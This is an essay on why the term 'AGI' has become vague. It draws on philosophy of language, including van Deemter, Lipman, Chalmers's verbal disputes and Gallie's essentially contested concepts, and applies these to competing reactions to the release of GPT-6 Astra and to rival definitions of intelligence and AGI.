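Ann and Bob both treat "blue" as a sharp category. In *Vagueness Facilitates Search*, the computer scientist Kees van Deemter argues that Bob would do better to allow for borderline cases. In his example, one of 1,000 eunuchs in Beijing's Forbidden City has stolen a diamond from the Emperor. A dying witness says the thief is tall. The Emperor's men search the suspects one by one until they find the diamond.

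| How the searchers understand "tall" | Expected number of searches |
|---|---|
| They have no description | 500 |
| Sharp: the 500 tallest men, including the thief | 250 |
| Sharp: the 500 tallest men, but the witness had a looser standard and the thief is not among them | 750 |
| Vague: 100 clear cases first, then 400 borderline cases | 175 |

In the third row the witness has made things worse, because the men search 500 innocent people before they start on the right group. The last row assumes that the thief is equally likely to be in the group of 100 and in the group of 400. If he is clearly tall, the men need 50 searches on average. If he is a borderline case, they need 300, because they search all 100 clearly tall people first and then an average of 200 borderline cases. The overall average is 175.

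The improvement from 250 to 175 comes entirely from the order of the search. The men search the same 500 suspects, but they start with the group in which each suspect is more likely to be the thief. If all 500 were equally likely to be the thief, the chance that he was among the clear cases would be 20 per cent, and the expected search would be 250 again. Borderline cases therefore help only because people are more likely to call a man "tall" the taller he is.

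Comparing the 175 with the 750 would also be unfair, since the vague search assumes that the thief is among the 500 tallest. Van Deemter makes a fairer comparison by having both searchers agree on who is clearly tall. Suppose they agree on the same 100 men, and the thief is not one of them. A searcher with a sharp concept now treats the other 900 alike and needs 550 searches on average. A searcher who recognises the 400 borderline cases and tries them next needs an average of 300 if the thief is one of them, but 750 if he is one of the 500 who are clearly not tall. Trying the borderline cases next can therefore lengthen the search, but it shortens it on average if the witness was much more likely to call a borderline man tall than to call a short man tall.

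The searchers could do better still by lining everyone up by height and starting with the tallest. They don't need to agree with the witness about how tall "tall" is, or even put a number on it. This helps because people can disagree about such numbers. When Parikh asked people in Sicily to what degree a handkerchief is an item of clothing, they gave very different numbers.

It is harder to rank AI systems by how close they are to AGI than to rank people by height. Height is a single scale, so anyone taller than a tall man is also tall. AI systems have uneven abilities, so two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about which of two systems is closer to AGI. A listener can still separate clear cases from borderline ones. A participant in the discussion of *AGI is Here* suggests the phrase "minimum viable AGI" for systems that can reasonably be called AGI, though not everyone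 would call them that. In effect, the phrase is a label for borderline cases, like the 400 borderline suspects in the height example.

### Whether a precise word would do better

In *Why is Language Vague?*, the economist Barton Lipman (2025) presents a model in which vagueness never helps people who want the same thing. The speaker sees something, such as a person's height, and sends one of a limited number of messages. The listener acts on the message, and both receive the same payoff. A word is precise if the speaker uses it for a definite set of heights. Lipman represents a vague word as one that the speaker uses partly at random, so that a man of middling height is sometimes called "tall" and sometimes "short". The payoff from a random policy is an average of the payoffs from the definite policies it mixes. An average cannot be higher than its largest member, so at least one definite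 policy does as well or better.

In one of Lipman's examples, a driver has to collect a stranger, Mr X, who is standing with two other people at an airport. The driver can rank the three by height but may approach only one of them. With no information about Mr X, the driver succeeds a third of the time. If all heights between a minimum and a maximum are equally common, the best two-word language uses "tall" for anyone above the median and "short" for everyone else. The driver then approaches the tallest person on hearing "tall" and the shortest on hearing "short", and succeeds 58 per cent of the time.

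Suppose instead that the speaker uses "tall" vaguely, and the probability of calling someone "tall" rises steadily from 0 for the shortest possible person to 1 for the tallest. The driver then succeeds 50 per cent of the time. This is much better than silence but worse than using the word precisely, because the speaker sometimes calls a fairly tall man "short" and sends the driver to the wrong end of the group.

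Lipman rejects several obvious defences of vagueness:

- Speakers often can't see a person's exact height. They could still have a precise rule about what to say when they are unsure.
- "Tall" means something different for a newborn baby and for a basketball player. A precise language could have a different cut-off for each.
- Listeners don't know how a particular speaker uses the word. In the model, everyone would do at least as well if speakers all used it in the same way.

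Van Deemter's reply to the last point is that Lipman's theorem assumes the listener knows the speaker's policy, whereas in practice mismatches are unavoidable. For example, people's eyes differ, so they cannot agree exactly on which things are blue. The two results are compatible. Lipman shows that people would lose nothing by agreeing on the best precise language if agreeing took no effort, while Van Deemter shows how a listener can cope without such an agreement, as when the Emperor cannot settle a definition of "tall" with a witness who has died.

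Lipman thinks his theorem reveals a fault in the models, and he does not conclude that people should give up vague words. The abstract of his paper reads only "I don't know". He suspects that people's view of the world is itself vague, which existing models cannot represent. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, argue that the fault is in his definition of vagueness. The definition seems to make $x\le y$ and $y\ge x$ vague when a mathematician chooses between them at random, although both are precise. Égré and Spector instead call a word vague if its meaning leaves a threshold open. They describe cases in which a listener learns more from such a word than from the precise alternatives, because it conveys how unsure the speaker is. Lipman answers that this depends on speakers finding it harder to state their probabilities directly. They usually do, but then the advantage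 of vague words is that they save effort.

Experiments also give some reason to be cautious about the benefits of vagueness. In *The utility of vagueness*, Green and van Deemter report that people were quicker to pick out a square "with many dots" than one "with 45 dots", but this advantage had other possible explanations. In a later experiment, people responded faster to instructions without numbers than to instructions with them, but no faster to "few dots" than to "the fewest dots", or to "about 20 dots" than to "16 dots". In a further experiment with 38 people, vague wording made no reliable difference overall, although it helped slightly when people only had to compare the squares. These experiments measured reaction times to dots on a screen, so they do not test van Deemter's argument about searching, but they do show that a vague word can seem useful because it is short or easy to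 process.

The practical lesson from Lipman for AGI is that people who can easily agree on a definition should usually do so, even if the term was already working fairly well. Two colleagues who plan to discuss AGI for an afternoon can spend the first five minutes defining it. Readers of a newspaper article have no such opportunity, and their position is closer to the Emperor's.

### How far people's concepts differ

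Neither Ann nor Bob knew that they disagreed about 100 books. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues tested whether people notice such differences. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half about animals and half about politicians. Each participant had one target, such as a finch, and judged which member of each of 36 pairs was more similar to it, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Participants answered every question twice, and each time guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

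Participants gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, so they were not just guessing. But different people agreed with each other only 50 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then used a statistical method that allowed for inconsistent answers to group people who seemed to share a concept. They found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept in the sample and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two randomly chosen people shared a concept was roughly 14 to 70 per cent for the animals and 13 to 33 per cent for the politicians.

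The participants were largely unaware of this. They expected about two thirds of people to agree with them whatever the true figure was, except that they gave higher estimates when it was above about 80 per cent. Even people whose answer almost nobody else gave tended to think they were in the majority.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked 1,000 people questions such as "Is a finch smart?" and found a similar number of concepts. Most participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

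Marti and colleagues asked people what finches are like, not which birds are finches, so putting the 50 per cent into the information formula would not show that the word "finch" conveys nothing. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still agree on which birds are finches. The study is better evidence about overconfidence. If people overestimate how many others share their idea of a finch, they may well do the same with AGI, which nobody has ever seen.

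People also differ over clear cases. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues had 253 people adjust cartoon faces to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, and asked 684 others to rate the results. Raters disagreed most about the ambiguous faces when judging whether a face showed a positive or a negative emotion. But their ratings of how happy a face was varied more for the clearly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. Deciding how to classify the borderline cases would not remove that kind of difference.

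### AGI from a distance and close up

How much a word tells a listener also depends on which cases people are discussing. In a 2026 essay, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related concepts. OpenAI alone has used two definitions, the one in its charter and another about systems "generally smarter than humans".

Toner doesn't object to fuzziness itself, and points out that love and justice are fuzzy too. She thinks "AGI" worked well in the early 2000s, when people used it to contrast future systems with programs that could only filter spam or recognise zip codes. Every definition was then far beyond existing AI, in roughly the same direction. If AI had improved smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because its abilities turned out to be uneven,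 it meets some definitions long before others. The best current systems fall among the various definitions, so the term no longer indicates a particular direction. Toner describes three people who think they are discussing the same thing, when one means OpenAI's model o3 with access to tools, another an AI that could run civilization without humans, and the third a conscious machine that works just like a human brain.

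The information measure can express this argument. Suppose people agree about every clear case, and are no better than a coin toss on a fraction $d$ of the cases under discussion. Then

$$a=1-\frac{d}{2}.$$

Assuming, as before, that the cases split evenly, the word conveys 0.53 bits if a fifth of them are disputed (90 per cent agreement), 0.19 bits if half are, and nothing if all are. The information disappears, without anyone changing their definition, when people stop talking about spam filters and imaginary robots and start talking about the systems that now exist.

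This had begun by 2023, when a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recounts that people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Toner dates the change to 2022, when the first version of ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

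Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replies that a concept can become more ambiguous as people approach it without having been meaningless from the start. For example, a road sign to London is useful to a driver leaving Edinburgh, even though passengers near the city can argue about whether they have arrived, because the M25 motorway, the boundary of Greater London and the London postal district are all in different places. This is a good answer to critics who call AGI a meaningless concept, but it doesn't refute Toner's argument, since she agrees that the term used to be useful.

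An undefined term like "AGI" is more useful in a forecast when the gap between the dates on which AI would meet its easiest and hardest definitions is small compared with the time until the first date. Suppose AI meets the hardest serious definition of AGI ten years after it meets the easiest. Fifty years before AI meets the easiest definition, a forecast that AGI is fifty to sixty years away is very informative. On the day AI meets it, the same ten-year range runs from "now" to "a decade from now", which covers most of what people were arguing about.

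The term "AGI" can also remain useful for some purposes when it is too vague for others. Toner notes that the vagueness does no harm in "AGI-pilled", slang for believing that AI will soon be extremely good and extremely important. A listener who hears that a colleague is AGI-pilled learns something about the colleague's general outlook without needing to know which definition of AGI the colleague prefers. Toner would replace the term mainly in claims about when AGI will arrive or what will happen when it does.

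### Signs that a term has stopped informing

People rarely have the data to calculate bits during a conversation, but they can look for signs that a term tells them little. The most obvious sign is that the term excludes nothing. If a forecaster says AGI will arrive within five years, a listener can ask what the world would look like in five years if the forecast were wrong. If the forecaster can't describe such a world, they haven't predicted anything. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, which agrees with Toner, recommends more specific terms partly because they make it easier to show that a theory is false.

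Another symptom is that listeners draw opposite conclusions from the same statement. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd wrote earlier in 2026 that AI systems were already superhuman at recalling information and at expert level on coding tasks lasting several hours, but worse than almost all humans at managing anything longer than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. One listener told only that "AGI is here" might expect a machine that can deal with the contractor, while another might expect one that can write the code. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to such differences.

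A speaker can check how much listeners learn from an undefined term by using it and then asking a few of them what they expect the system to be able to do. The question should be about abilities rather than consequences, because two people who understand "AGI" in the same way may still disagree about whether it will raise wages.

Even "able to do" can mean different things. A commenter on *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* asks when humans became able to design a rocket to the moon. The normal answer is the 1960s. One could also say the Stone Age, since people then lacked only the right surroundings, or say that humans still can't, because no single person could do it alone in a room with a notepad. People who define AGI as a machine that can do what humans can do might mean any of these.

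The speaker may also be unable to name a counterexample. Muehlhauser could name one, Kludge AI, but a speaker who can't may be repeating a word they have heard without knowing what it rules out, even if other people use it informatively. The counterexample should be a system that the listener might otherwise have taken for an AGI. A thermostat is too easy, for the same reason that 98 per cent agreement can be worthless. Someone who says that AGI has arrived could name the most capable system that they think falls just short of it, and someone who denies it could describe the least capable system that would change their mind.

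## Telling a dispute about a word from a dispute about facts

At the start of Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Brockman defined North Dakota as part of the Midwest, and he did. Some Americans would say it isn't. They know where North Dakota is, but they use "Midwest" for a different area. When people disagree about whether AGI has arrived, they may disagree about what AI systems can do, or they may only be using "AGI" differently, and it is often hard to tell which.

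Philosophers usually illustrate verbal disputes with a case from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. People who disagree about whether the man has gone round the squirrel have nothing left to argue about once they distinguish two meanings of "going round". He has if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it.

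In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal if the parties disagree only because they differ about what some word means. Whether a dispute is verbal therefore depends on the people as well as the sentence they disagree about. Two people who both accept the OpenAI charter's definition of AGI may disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is an AGI because they disagree about how well it does most paid work. If only one of them accepts that definition, they could disagree about whether Astra is an AGI while agreeing on everything it can do. Many disputes are partly verbal and partly factual.

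### Banning the word

One could ask each person for a definition, but people are often bad at defining the words they use. Chalmers suggests doing without the word instead:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary on which the parties still disagree, and which is part of what they were arguing about.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about facts, and the parties can argue about that sentence. If there isn't, the dispute is verbal, apart from some exceptions.

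People who disagree about whether a man is a murderer can usually drop the word and find that they still disagree about a fact, such as whether he stabbed anyone. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet tend to agree about its size and orbit, so if they drop the word "planet", they may have nothing left to disagree about.

Chalmers has a rough test for whether a narrower claim is part of the original dispute. If the parties came to agree that the narrower claim was true, they should then agree that the original claim was true, and likewise if they came to agree that it was false. He excludes claims that matter only because they affect the choice of words. For example, two astronomers arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may disagree about whether to respect tradition, but this only affects how they want to use "planet".

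The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave similar advice in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), named after a party game in which players have to describe a word without saying it. In his example, Albert says a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. Once they give up the word "sound", Albert says the tree causes vibrations, Barry says it causes no experience of hearing, and each can accept the other's claim.

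Yudkowsky bans synonyms too, and warns against inventing a replacement word. Someone who replaces "AGI" with "truly intelligent machine" has made no progress. The exercise can also reveal disagreements that a shared word was hiding. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would expect artificial intelligence within thirty years, but that they would describe quite different things if they couldn't use the term.

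For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers gives each meaning of the word its own subscript. Suppose one person says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. These become $\text{freedom}_1$ and $\text{freedom}_2$. If the two people still disagree about, for example, whether moral responsibility requires $\text{freedom}_2$, they have found a better question to argue about. If they agree about everything else concerning the two, they were probably only arguing about the label. The subscripts break Yudkowsky's rule against new words, but they do no harm as long as everyone treats them as abbreviations.

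### What people said about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Brockman told journalists it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He thought people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He considered Astra's ability to operate a user's computer particularly important. According to AGI Society, he said in the Stratechery interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days after the release, Huang posted that AGI had arrived, his second such announcement of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents the first time.

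The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected Huang's claim, citing a list of ten very different tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The two had agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if Astra didn't fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old.

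Musser collected three further opinions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and he counts the first large language models as general, though barely articulate, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness replies that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human being and would learn better while reading far less than the whole internet. Goertzel has been using Astra and says that it gets his work done faster but lacks a creative spark.

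| Person | Has AGI arrived? | Criterion | A claim they make, or could make, without "AGI" | Do the others dispute that claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | Yes, probably with Astra | None stated | Astra can operate a computer, often at superhuman speed | Apparently not |
| Huang | Yes | None stated | None | Nothing to dispute |
| Agüera y Arcas | Yes, years ago | Open-ended language ability | People can ask language models to do an open-ended range of things | Apparently not |
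| Marcus | No | At least eight of ten set tasks | Astra cannot do eight of the ten | Perhaps Brockman and Huang |
| Walsh | Doubtful | All human cognitive abilities | Astra fails at something trivial for an eight-year-old | Perhaps Brockman and Huang |
| Bach | No | Learning well from far less data | Language models need much more text than a person reads | Apparently not |
| Goertzel | No | A creative spark | Astra does nothing that Goertzel couldn't do more slowly | Unclear |

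The claims in the fourth column could all be true. Astra could be very fast at filling in web forms, accept almost any request, fail three of Marcus's tasks, and have read far more than any person. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that much of the dispute is verbal. People can still disagree about whether compatible claims are true. Brockman, for example, may believe that Astra can do eight of the ten tasks.

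Even then, the ten tasks might not be what divides Brockman and Marcus. If both came to agree that Astra could do eight of them, Marcus would have strong evidence, by his own standard, that it was general. But nothing Brockman has said commits him to withdrawing "we're there" if both came to agree that it could do only five. By Chalmers's test, the tasks are part of the dispute only if each man would change his mind when the result went against him. A moderator could ask them whether they would.

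Agüera y Arcas and Bach's dispute about generality seems largely verbal. Let $\text{AGI}_1$ be a system that people can ask to do an open-ended range of things, and let $\text{AGI}_2$ be one that learns better than a person from less reading. Bach could accept that current models are $\text{AGI}_1$, and Agüera y Arcas could accept that they aren't $\text{AGI}_2$. They might still disagree about future systems. Agüera y Arcas thinks language gives a model access to ever more abilities, because the model's linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separate. In people they are, since someone with brain damage can lose the use of words and still do mathematics or play chess. If Bach thinks models trained on so much text will remain bad at learning anything new, then the two disagree about what future systems will be able to do, as well as what to call them.

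The people who say that AGI exists agree with each other less than they seem to, because they apparently mean different things by "AGI". By Agüera y Arcas's criterion, AGI was here by 2023, when he and Peter Norvig published an essay saying so. Brockman thinks it may have arrived with Astra.

Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney does not believe that Astra is an AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it against. Her reason supports withholding judgment, and it counts equally against Marcus's claim that Astra is not an AGI and Brockman's claim that it is.

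### When banning the word isn't enough

The words that replace "AGI" may be just as disputed. "Creative spark" is an example, so one has to ban it too and ask what Goertzel thinks is missing. He might mean that Astra hasn't discovered anything that people had failed to discover. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. So an AI system has made such a discovery, but that doesn't show that Astra can. Goertzel might also mean that a system should invent its own methods or choose its own questions. It is easier to investigate whether Astra can do each of these things than whether it has a "creative spark".

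Chalmers recommends banning one disputed word after another until the parties reach words they use alike, but sometimes they run out of words first. Suppose two people agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behaviour but disagree about whether the mouse is conscious. Without the word "conscious", they can restate the question only in equivalent phrases, such as whether the mouse has experiences or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse. Chalmers thinks they still have a real disagreement, involving a concept too basic to explain in simpler terms. He takes the same view of the moral "ought". Daniel Dennett, by contrast, thought that once the facts about how a mind functions were settled, any further question about consciousness would be empty.

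Agüera y Arcas observes that some people who use the term "AGI" want to know whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. If they stop using the term, they still have to ask whether Astra is conscious, and philosophers disagree about whether the word "conscious" can be dropped too.

Most disputes about AGI are more like Chalmers's contrasting example, "car". If two people agree about an object's wheels, engine and everything else, but disagree about whether it is a car, their dispute is clearly verbal. The same is true of "AGI" as long as people use it to describe what a system can do.

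Someone who can't restate a claim on the spot may still have meant something by it. Most people couldn't explain what red is without mentioning colours, but they know what they mean by the word.

Finally, the parties may agree about $\text{AGI}_1$ and $\text{AGI}_2$ but still insist that they disagree about which one is really AGI. Chalmers replies that they can find out how a community uses the word, but that nothing else important depends on the answer unless they care about the language itself. He makes an exception for cases in which applying the word has consequences.

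### Why people keep arguing about the word

In a Monty Python sketch, a customer pays for an argument and complains that he is getting mere contradiction. He and the man he paid disagree about the word "argument", but they can't set the dispute aside, because it determines whether he got what he paid for. Chalmers says disputes about words matter in the same way for laws, contracts and promises. He also mentions words like "torture", which affect how people feel about an act even after they agree on what happened.

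Sometimes people argue about a word because they want others to use it in a certain way. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this "metalinguistic negotiation". They start from an example by the philosopher R. M. Hare, though they reject its stereotypes. A missionary meets cannibals who use "good" as a word of praise, as he does, but apply it to people who collect many scalps. Hare thought the missionary and the cannibals obviously disagree, and concluded that they must mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell reject this inference, arguing that people can mean different things by a word and still disagree, because each may be urging the other to use it differently.

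People who disagree about how to use a word usually don't say so. They just say "that isn't good" or "that isn't AGI". They may be trying to choose between two meanings of an ambiguous word or to decide which borderline cases a vague word covers. Sundell and Plunkett, in *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, think that even many debates within philosophy are of this kind.

Johnson openly argues about what "general intelligence" should mean. She objects that the OpenAI charter's definition favours economic productivity over care, ethical judgment and social knowledge, and asks why economic value should set the threshold. No fact about Astra could settle her objection. OpenAI can stipulate whatever meaning it likes, but she can still argue that other people should not adopt it.

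*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that whoever fixes the definition of AGI decides when people can say it has arrived, which can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. Huang has an obvious interest in which definition people adopt. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with another 400,000 on the way. This doesn't make Huang wrong, but it is a reason to ask him for a criterion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but marketing terms can matter a great deal to buyers and investors even if they are useless to researchers.

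Pointing out that the parties mean different things by a word often shows whether they are negotiating its meaning or misunderstanding each other. If they lose interest, they had misunderstood each other. If they carry on, they probably care about who gets to use the word, and they need a different sort of argument. A test result can show that Astra meets a criterion, but whether people should adopt that criterion depends on what they want the word for.

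Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. They aren't sufficient because two colleagues, for instance, might negotiate about which emails to label "urgent" without differing in their values. So even if people are negotiating over "AGI", we still need to find out whether they disagree about values and, if so, which ones.

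### Essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) thought that arguments about the proper use of some words never end, even though nobody is confused. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, he imagines a bowling game with no scores or judges, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" and try to convert everyone else. They can all give respectable reasons, but no general principle decides between them.

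Gallie sets out seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. The word credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably disagree about which parts matter most.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and defends that use against theirs.
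6. All sides derive their use from an original example, or exemplar, whose authority they accept.
7. It is plausible that the competition between them helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

Gallie added the last two conditions because a word that people were simply confused about could meet the first five. If some of the bowlers were playing a different game, their supporters would have nothing to argue about. They are playing one game because every team learned it by imitating the same earlier players. Democracy is one of his real examples. Some people think it is mainly the power of a majority to remove governments, others equal access to political office, and others the continuous participation of citizens. All can claim to continue a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality.

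*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that "intelligence" meets several of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept, because it is a term of appraisal, is complex and open to revision, and is used by rival parties who know they are contesting it. Bach and Agüera y Arcas rank efficient learning and breadth differently, which suggests that "intelligence" meets the third condition as well. *Definitional alignment* leaves open whether the parties share an exemplar. This is a large gap if Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, is right that the exemplar is the key to Gallie's theory and that other interpreters have wrongly played it down.

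Human beings are the obvious candidate for the exemplar. They are versatile, learn a great deal from little reading, and have original ideas. Agüera y Arcas, Bach and Goertzel each emphasise one of these abilities, much as Gallie's teams emphasise speed or direction. But Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and Bach wants a system that learns much better than people do. That may not disqualify human beings, because Gallie allowed a team to improve on the exemplar's play, but it gives them less authority than the original players have in the bowling game.

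The seventh condition is harder to assess. Competition between ideas of intelligence has had some benefits. For example, François Chollet thinks of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and his ARC puzzles test something that knowledge exams don't. But Gallie warned that such competition can do more harm than good, or even hinder the activity that people were trying to improve.

"AGI" fits less well than "intelligence". People who fear AGI don't use the term as praise, and a legislator could stipulate a meaning for it without claiming that it captures what is best about human thought. But when people say that a system isn't *really* AGI, they are often relying on their idea of intelligence, which is itself disputed.

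*Definitional alignment* predicts, even from the partial fit, that evidence about what AI systems can do will not end the argument by itself. This seems right, and it is compatible with Chalmers's method. If Gallie's supporters gave up the phrase "the champions", they could agree about every team's speed, direction and spin and still disagree about who played best, and "best" may be as hard to replace as "ought". Similarly, people who agree about everything Astra can do may disagree about which of its abilities or failures matter most, and they can argue about that without the word "AGI".

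## Looking for a definition in how people already use the term

When people agree about everything Astra can do but not about whether it is an AGI, they might try to find out what "AGI" already means. Philosophers have long done this for words such as "knowledge", using a procedure they call conceptual analysis:

1. Collect clear cases of things the term applies to and things it doesn't apply to.
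2. Propose conditions that are necessary (everything the term applies to meets them) and jointly sufficient (the term applies to everything that meets them all).
3. Look for counterexamples, which are things that meet the conditions but don't deserve the name, or deserve it without meeting the conditions.
4. Repair the definition and look again.

"A car that moves with nobody steering it" failed as a definition of "self-driving car" because it includes a parked car that rolls away when its brake fails. The definition could be changed to "a car whose own equipment steers it". This excludes the runaway car but includes a car that keeps to its lane on the motorway while the driver watches the road. A second revision might be "a car whose own equipment can complete an ordinary trip with nobody ready to take over". This excludes Navlab, which needed a human driver for a small part of its trip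 across America. Navlab is a counterexample only if people would have called it self-driving.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three grades of adequacy for definitions. A definition meets the lowest grade if it has no counterexamples among actual things, and the second if it has none among possible things either. "Water is H₂O" meets the second because, on Kripke and Putnam's view, a liquid that looked and tasted like water but consisted of other molecules would not be water. The highest grade requires the definition to have the same meaning as the term, which an absence of counterexamples does not guarantee.

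Chemists learned that water is H₂O by studying samples of it. There are no agreed samples of AGI, so an analyst has to study how people use the word, as a lexicographer would. Even the lowest grade of definition is now hard to reach. It was easy while nobody thought an AGI existed, but now anyone who thinks Astra is one will offer it as a counterexample to a demanding definition that excludes it.

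### Seventy definitions of intelligence

"Intelligence" has a longer history than "AGI", so there is more usage to study. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) reports that when two psychologists asked two dozen prominent colleagues to define the term in 1986, the answers all differed somewhat. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, Roger Schank as "getting better over time", and Edwin Boring as whatever intelligence tests measure.

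Legg and Hutter thought that many of these definitions expressed the same idea in different words. They found three common features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent dealing with its environment, it helps the agent succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they also turned into a formula. They left out learning and understanding because an agent would need both to succeed in such a wide range of environments.

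As an analysis of the everyday word, this definition has counterexamples. If two people are equally clever but one is much stronger, the stronger one can achieve more goals in more places without being more intelligent. Similarly, Bennett (2025) argues in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that it makes little sense to rate a program alone, because its success also depends on its hardware and its surroundings, including the people who judge the result. The definition may also be too demanding. Anne Anastasi, one of the psychologists in the collection, defined intelligence as the abilities a person needs to survive and advance within a particular culture. By that standard, someone who thrives in one village but would be helpless anywhere else could be highly intelligent.

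Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to argue that any definition is objectively correct, and they value definitions that are concise, precise and general. These qualities are good reasons to adopt a definition, but they aren't evidence that people already use the term that way. Their survey starts by analysing existing usage, but its conclusion is closer to explication.

Chollet points out that the summary joins two ideas, skill ("achieve goals") and adaptability ("a wide range of environments"). In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined AI by skill, as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy leaned towards adaptability, and a later paraphrase of his view describes AI as machines doing tasks that they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. The two go together in people, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must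 therefore be good at learning. A chess program, however, can be strong because its programmers were good at learning. Before such machines existed, people had little reason to decide whether "intelligence" meant the skill or the ability to acquire it, so their usage may not settle the question.

Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which is written as a dialogue, praises this definition but questions whether the "sprawling intuitive notion" can be reduced to it. This objection would matter more if Chollet were trying to describe ordinary usage. He thinks dictionary definitions help people check that they are discussing the same concept, but he wanted a definition that could guide research and measure progress.

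### What each definition counts as the achievement

Definitions of AGI disagree in similar ways. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sorts them by what each one counts as the achievement. In the OpenAI charter, it is doing paid work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the psychometric definition, which requires a system to match a well-educated adult in all ten broad domains of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-tested model of human cognition. These domains include reasoning, memory and perception.

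Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, from *Position* (2023), rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. The levels run from "emerging" through "competent" to "superhuman". Google DeepMind placed the language models of the time at "emerging AGI", and thought "competent AGI" best matched what most people had meant by the term. Its newer *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) adds a list of the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match, which brings it closer to Hendrycks and colleagues' approach. In 2014 Goertzel described an AGI as, roughly, a synthetic intelligence with a general scope that is good at generalising across goals and contexts.

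| Definition | What counts as the achievement | An awkward case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Many separate programs that can each do one job might pass |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Reaching a given human standard across a wide range of non-physical tasks | A system that cannot make a cup of coffee might pass |
| Chollet's | Learning new skills efficiently | A fast learner that so far knows almost nothing might pass |
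| Goertzel's | Coping with many different goals and contexts | A system that is mediocre at everything might pass |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' | Matching a well-educated adult in all ten domains | A brilliant scientist with no long-term memory would fail |

Bennett defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. This excludes knowledgeable systems that can't learn, but it would probably exclude most people too.

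*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* divides the definitions differently, into four families based on how many tasks a system can do, how well it transfers learning to new tasks, which abilities it has, and whether it runs on a single mechanism that explains intelligence. It finds each family incomplete. A count of tasks ignores the resources the system needs to do them, a list of abilities is never finished, and nobody can check most of the proposed mechanisms.

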